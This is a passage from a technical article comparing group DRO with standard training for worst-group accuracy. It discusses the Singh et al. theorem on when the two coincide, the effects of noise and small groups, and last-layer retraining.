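The last row is the most useful comparison, and balancing again accounts for most of the gain. TabICL, another tabular foundation model, had a worst-group accuracy of 47.5% on the five data sets with an ordinary context. Choosing context rows so that the groups were balanced raised this to 72.0% without any training. Group DRO reached 71.8% on an ordinary neural network, and on TabPFN it was only 1.7 points ahead of TabICL with the balanced context.

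The 25-point advantage over TabPFN is also weaker evidence for the objective than it appears. The standard neural network had fixed settings and was selected by validation accuracy, while the group DRO models were selected by the score of their worst group or cluster. Group DRO led standard training of the same 8,320 parameters by 25.2 points, but the selection rule changed along with the objective.

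Defining groups partly by the label also makes the decision threshold matter a great deal. In the online-shopping data, about 85% of visits end without a purchase. Suppose one model correctly classifies 97% of those visits and 62% of purchases, and a second correctly classifies 86% of each. The second has much higher worst-group accuracy (86% compared with 62%) and a higher average over groups (86% compared with 79.5%), but lower accuracy over all visits (86% compared with about 92%). Lowering the first model's threshold for predicting a purchase might give much the same results as using the second model.

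None of the 30 baselines simply tunes that threshold. Kim and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight during full fine-tuning, which raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.4 points. But they kept the ordinary fine-tuning settings, so that run isn't a strong test of what class balance could do.

The role of the label also helps to reconcile these results with the success of trees in 2022. Gardner and colleagues measured accuracy across everyone in a demographic group, and a model that is accurate on average can do well on that measure. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy among members of a group who share one label, often the rarer one. There is no particular reason to expect XGBoost selected by validation loss to do well on this second measure.

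Group DRO can also lower worst-group accuracy when its groups are inferred. In Massachusetts, adapting TabPFN with clusters lowered its worst-group accuracy on census income from 77.0% to 70.9%, whereas adapting it with the true groups raised it to 79.3%. On the five data sets, accuracy fell from 72.6% with two clusters per class to 61.4% with eight. The method's automatic rule chose two every time, but a developer without true group labels could not directly check that choice.

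## Why does standard training so often match group DRO?

Standard training matches group DRO when a model is flexible enough to learn each group's own pattern and the features show which pattern applies. Improving the fit for one group then need not worsen it for another, so the same model minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Any remaining gaps between groups come from noisy outcomes, missing features or too few examples, which changing the objective can't fix. The objective matters when the model isn't flexible enough to fit every group well, or when a misleading cue is correlated with the label.

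### When both objectives have the same solution

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove this for the training loss. Let $F$ be the set of functions that the model can represent and $L_g(f)$ the average training loss of $f$ on group $g$. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The groups are recoverable. For every group $g$, $F$ contains a function $A_g$ that equals 1 for the group's training examples and 0 for all others.
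2. The model is expressive. If $f$, $f'$ and $h$ are in $F$, so is $h(x)f(x) + (1-h(x))f'(x)$.

The first condition holds if group membership is one of the inputs. It fails when groups overlap, but a developer can replace those groups with their combinations, such as older women. The second condition requires that the model be able to apply one rule to some people and another to everyone else. A deep enough decision tree can do this by splitting on the group first, and Singh and colleagues argue that large neural networks can do it too. They concede that the condition is hard to check for any particular kind of model.

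The proof swaps one rule for another. Suppose $f$ has the lowest average loss over all the training data, but some $f_g$ in $F$ has a lower loss on group $g$. The combined model

$$A_g(x)\,f_g(x) + (1 - A_g(x))\,f(x)$$

is also in $F$. It does better than $f$ on group $g$ and exactly as well on everyone else, so its average loss is lower, which contradicts the choice of $f$. Standard training therefore gives every group its lowest attainable loss, and no model can have a lower worst-group loss than that:

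$$\max_g L_g(f) = \max_g \min_{f' \in F} L_g(f') \le \min_{f' \in F} \max_g L_g(f')$$

This also rules out levelling down, which the minimax rule alone does not. With the usual classification loss, the model's risk estimates are calibrated within each group on the training data.

Singh and colleagues also show that a model does not need to infer which group each person belongs to if membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features contain. The best prediction for each person is then the same whatever their group.

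### Two groups, two cut-offs

Suppose the scores on a medical test are spread evenly between 0 and 10 in each of two groups, and group A contains 90% of people. The people with the disease are those who score above 4 in group A and above 6 in group B. A model that predicts disease above a single cut-off $t$ between 4 and 6 misses the disease in a share $(t-4)/10$ of group A and raises a false alarm for a share $(6-t)/10$ of group B. For simplicity, let the loss be the error rate.

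| Model | Objective | Error, group A | Error, group B | Error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | standard training ($t=4$) | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| One cut-off | group DRO ($t=5$) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One cut-off per group | either | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of objective affects which group bears the errors only when the model has to use the same cut-off for both groups. Even a linear model can use two cut-offs if group membership is an input, because it can then move the cut-off by 2 for group B.

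Now suppose group membership is not an input, but another feature identifies 60% of group B without including anyone from group A. Singh and colleagues prove that standard training is optimal for the part of a group that the model can identify this way. The remaining 40% of group B still share a cut-off with group A. Standard training sets that cut-off at 4, which gives group B an overall error of 8%, while group DRO sets it at about 4.6, which gives both groups an error of 5.7%. Group DRO's advantage for the worse-served group has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2.3.

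### How well does the theorem hold on real data?

Singh and colleagues compared standard training with the minimax algorithm of Diana and colleagues on 36 tabular data sets, always including group membership among the inputs. They used fixed settings, with no hyperparameter search. An ordinary significance test can't show that two methods are equally good, so they tested whether standard training was no more than 0.01 worse on the worst group, and whether the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. A small p-value supports the claim at the head of its column.

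| Model | Accuracy: at most 1 point worse | Accuracy: within 1 point | Log loss: at most 0.01 worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0004 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Linear support vector classifier | <0.0001 | 0.99 | <0.0001 |
| Decision tree, depth 8 | <0.0001 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Random forest | <0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Neural network | <0.0001 | 0.92 | <0.0001 |

These results are on held-out data, which the theorem does not cover. They are good evidence that standard training was not worse in accuracy, but they don't show that the two methods were equivalent, and the values near 1 in the middle column suggest that standard training was often more than a point better. The same pattern appeared in the training loss of random forests, where a true minimax solution could not have done worse than standard training, so the minimax algorithm probably stopped short of its optimum. Comparing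 standard training with separate models for each group avoids this problem, and there too standard training was at most a point worse in test accuracy for all five kinds of model.

The evidence that expressiveness explains this is weaker. Logistic regression and the linear classifier also passed the accuracy test, perhaps because having the group as an input was enough, as in the cut-off example. When the researchers limited the depth of decision trees, the p-values were 0.028 at depth 8, 0.0075 at depth 4 and 0.14 at depth 2. They took this as support for the theorem, but the p-values do not rise steadily as depth decreases, and failing to show equivalence at depth 2 does not prove a difference. The data sets are also less independent than the tests assume, because 24 of the 36 come from the same US census survey.

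### What neither objective can remove

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits a group's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias comes from a model that can't represent the right rule, and variance comes from training on a limited sample. Noise is the error that even the best predictor would make with the available features. If two groups have different noise, a model can equalise their errors only by using new information or by adding bias or variance to one of them.

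To see what noise does to group DRO, suppose that 25% of the recorded outcomes in group B are wrong, at random.

| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, standard training ($t=4$) | 0% | 35% |
| One cut-off, group DRO ($t=6$) | 20% | 25% |
| One cut-off, smallest worst regret ($t \approx 4.7$) | 6.7% | 31.7% |
| One cut-off per group, standard training | 0% | 25% |

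No model gets group B's error below 25%. If both groups share one cut-off, group DRO uses the ideal one for group B and ignores the added error for group A, because group A's error never reaches 25%. If each group has its own cut-off, standard training already gets group B's error down to 25%. Group DRO would still keep adding weight to group B, but this wouldn't reduce its error further.

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, give the general condition for linear regression. Let $\beta_k$ be the best parameters for group $k$, $\sigma_k^2$ the variance that they leave unexplained, and $\Sigma_k$ the covariance of the group's inputs. The loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ is

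$$L_k(\theta) = (\theta-\beta_k)^\top \Sigma_k (\theta-\beta_k) + \sigma_k^2$$

Group DRO settles on group $k$'s own best model whenever

$$\sigma_k^2 \ge \max_{l \ne k} \left\{ (\beta_k-\beta_l)^\top \Sigma_l (\beta_k-\beta_l) + \sigma_l^2 \right\}$$

In other words, group $k$ is so noisy that every other group has an equal or lower loss even with group $k$'s model. Standard training doesn't have this weakness, because the noise terms only add a constant to the average loss. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) likewise warns that a few noisy sites can dominate a study that pools several.

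Missing features have much the same effect as noise. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) studies patients who have had different medical tests. If two groups come from the same population and one has had all the other's tests plus some extra ones, the group with more tests has an equal or lower best attainable loss, as long as the model can ignore the extra tests. Group DRO may then concentrate on the patients with fewer tests, even though their problem is missing information.

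Their remedy is to subtract an estimate of each group's best attainable loss before comparing groups, a version of the regret objective that Słowik and Bottou suggested. On NHANES, a US health survey, the groups' best losses were close together, and plain group DRO trained on the features all patients shared had the lowest worst-group loss. It scored 0.523, compared with 0.551 for standard training on the same features and 0.548 for their method. When they gave the groups separate features so that the best losses differed more, their method did best, but that comparison left out plain group DRO because the groups no longer shared any features to train it on.

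Features can also be present but badly measured. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that in linear regression, measurement error alone can give groups different losses, and that neither more data nor a separate model for each group removes the difference. Measuring the same feature several times can help developers estimate the error and correct for it.

### How finite data break the theorem

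The theorem concerns loss on the training data. A network that memorises its training set satisfies the theorem trivially but may still do badly on new people.

In the earlier example with clean labels and a cut-off for each group, suppose the training data contain only 10 people from group B. Any cut-off between the highest-scoring healthy person and the lowest-scoring ill one has zero training error. A cut-off at the midpoint would be wrong for about 5% of new people in group B. Weighting the 10 people more heavily doesn't narrow the range. With 100 people, the error would be about 0.5%.

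Too much flexibility can even hurt. If the true cut-offs were 4 and 4.2, group B would lose only 2 points if the model used group A's cut-off for everyone, compared with the 5 it loses when the model learns a separate cut-off from 10 people. Group DRO changes how much weight a planner gives to a group's errors, but not how much information the data contain about that group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates these two factors in its theory.

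In theoretical work from 2026, the limit is also group size. Han and colleagues show that their relative-improvement criterion converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in a group. The guarantee for the bilevel method of Shen and colleagues depends on the number of both training and validation examples in the smallest group.

It is also hard to tell whether a small group has reached its limit. Konti and colleagues estimate the best attainable loss by cross-validation, then lower the estimate by a margin for uncertainty so that they don't neglect a group by mistake. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which made the hospital appear to have much more room for improvement.

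### Are the features from standard training good enough?

Singh and colleagues' result does not apply to groups that combine the label with a cue, such as waterbirds on land, because identifying such a group requires the label as well as the features. Suppose that 30% of the people with a certain set of features are ill. Standard training classifies them all as healthy, so it misclassifies every ill person among them. A more flexible model would make the same errors, and moving them from one label to the other requires a different weighting or decision threshold. This helps to explain why group DRO does better in studies of misleading cues than in studies of age, sex or race.

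Even there, what standard training lacks may lie mostly in the network's last layer. In 2022, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with standard training, group DRO and reweighting (*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*). They then refitted the last layer of each network on validation data balanced by group, a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR).

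| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Original last layer | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Izmailov and colleagues found that, across six image and text data sets, no method beat standard training by more than one or two points once they refitted every network's last layer. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO models. They conclude that standard training learns the useful features but gives them too little weight in the last layer, and that group DRO mainly corrects those weights. They searched group DRO's settings for worst-group accuracy but not standard training's, so uneven tuning can't explain this result.

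Why would the last layer go wrong? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) offers one account, based on an idealised model of a neural network. If $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and of the reliable feature, and $\alpha$ measures how often the cue agrees with the label, the network learns the cue faster at first when

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

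The cue has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the reliable feature with 95% agreement, but twice as strong with 75% agreement. Extra capacity does not fix this. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models relied more on the cue even when training gave small groups extra weight.

Pretraining accounts for much of the quality of the features. A pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, and training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. When Izmailov and colleagues started from random parameters instead, the figure was 56%. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

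Later studies limit the claim. Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where a misleading cue was the main problem and by 11.9 points where the classes were unequal in size. It gained nothing where an attribute was rare, such as an identity mentioned in a comment, and rebalancing the training of the features gained only 1.1 points there. Neither approach helped when the test data contained attributes that were absent from training. A small demographic group is more like a rare attribute than a misleading cue, so rebalancing only the last layer may do little for such a group.

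The benefit of refitting the last layer also depends on the mix of groups in the held-out data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why refitting had seemed to work even when that data was as unbalanced as the training set. Their experiments did not support their initial explanation, which was a difference in how networks represent familiar and new examples. Refitting did not improve on standard training when the held-out data had the same mix of groups as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the mix was more even. Two methods that had appeared to work without group labels in fact balanced the groups indirectly.

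The weakness may extend beyond the last layer. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) changes the step before it, where an image network normally averages each feature over the whole picture. Giving some regions more weight than others made it easier to separate an object from its background, and the method often beat the strongest methods that use group labels. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO usually did better than DFR because it updates the whole network. It was also much slower, often needing several hundred epochs where DFR needed a few. Their networks were not pretrained, so a new last layer probably had poorer features to use.

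### When should group DRO help?

Group DRO can improve on standard training when at least one of the theorem's conditions fails, or when good performance on the training data doesn't carry over to new data.

| Situation | Why the objective matters |
|---|---|
| The model has limited capacity | It can't fit every group's pattern, so the groups compete |
| Regularisation is strong or training is short | Even a large network makes training errors, and the objective decides which groups get them |
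| The features don't reveal the group, and the groups need different rules | The model has to apply one rule to people who need different ones |
| The groups depend on the label | Better accuracy on one label can mean worse accuracy on the other |
| A cue works for most training examples but fails for many test examples | The average loss rewards relying on the cue, while the small groups penalise it |

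Even then, group DRO can improve on standard training only if the worst group has enough examples to learn from and its loss can still be reduced. MultiNLI probably meets both requirements, since group DRO's worst-group accuracy there was well above that of standard or balanced training.

Capacity is the least settled of these conditions. By the theorem, group DRO should matter less for larger models, but *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports the opposite for language models. Its variant of group DRO helped most on the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, where it lowered validation loss for all nine groups compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Standard group DRO also beat ordinary fine-tuning at that size, though the variant's losses were on average 34.4% lower than standard group DRO's. The theorem concerns training loss, so these validation results don't contradict it. A large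 model can fit every group under either objective and still generalise better under one of them.
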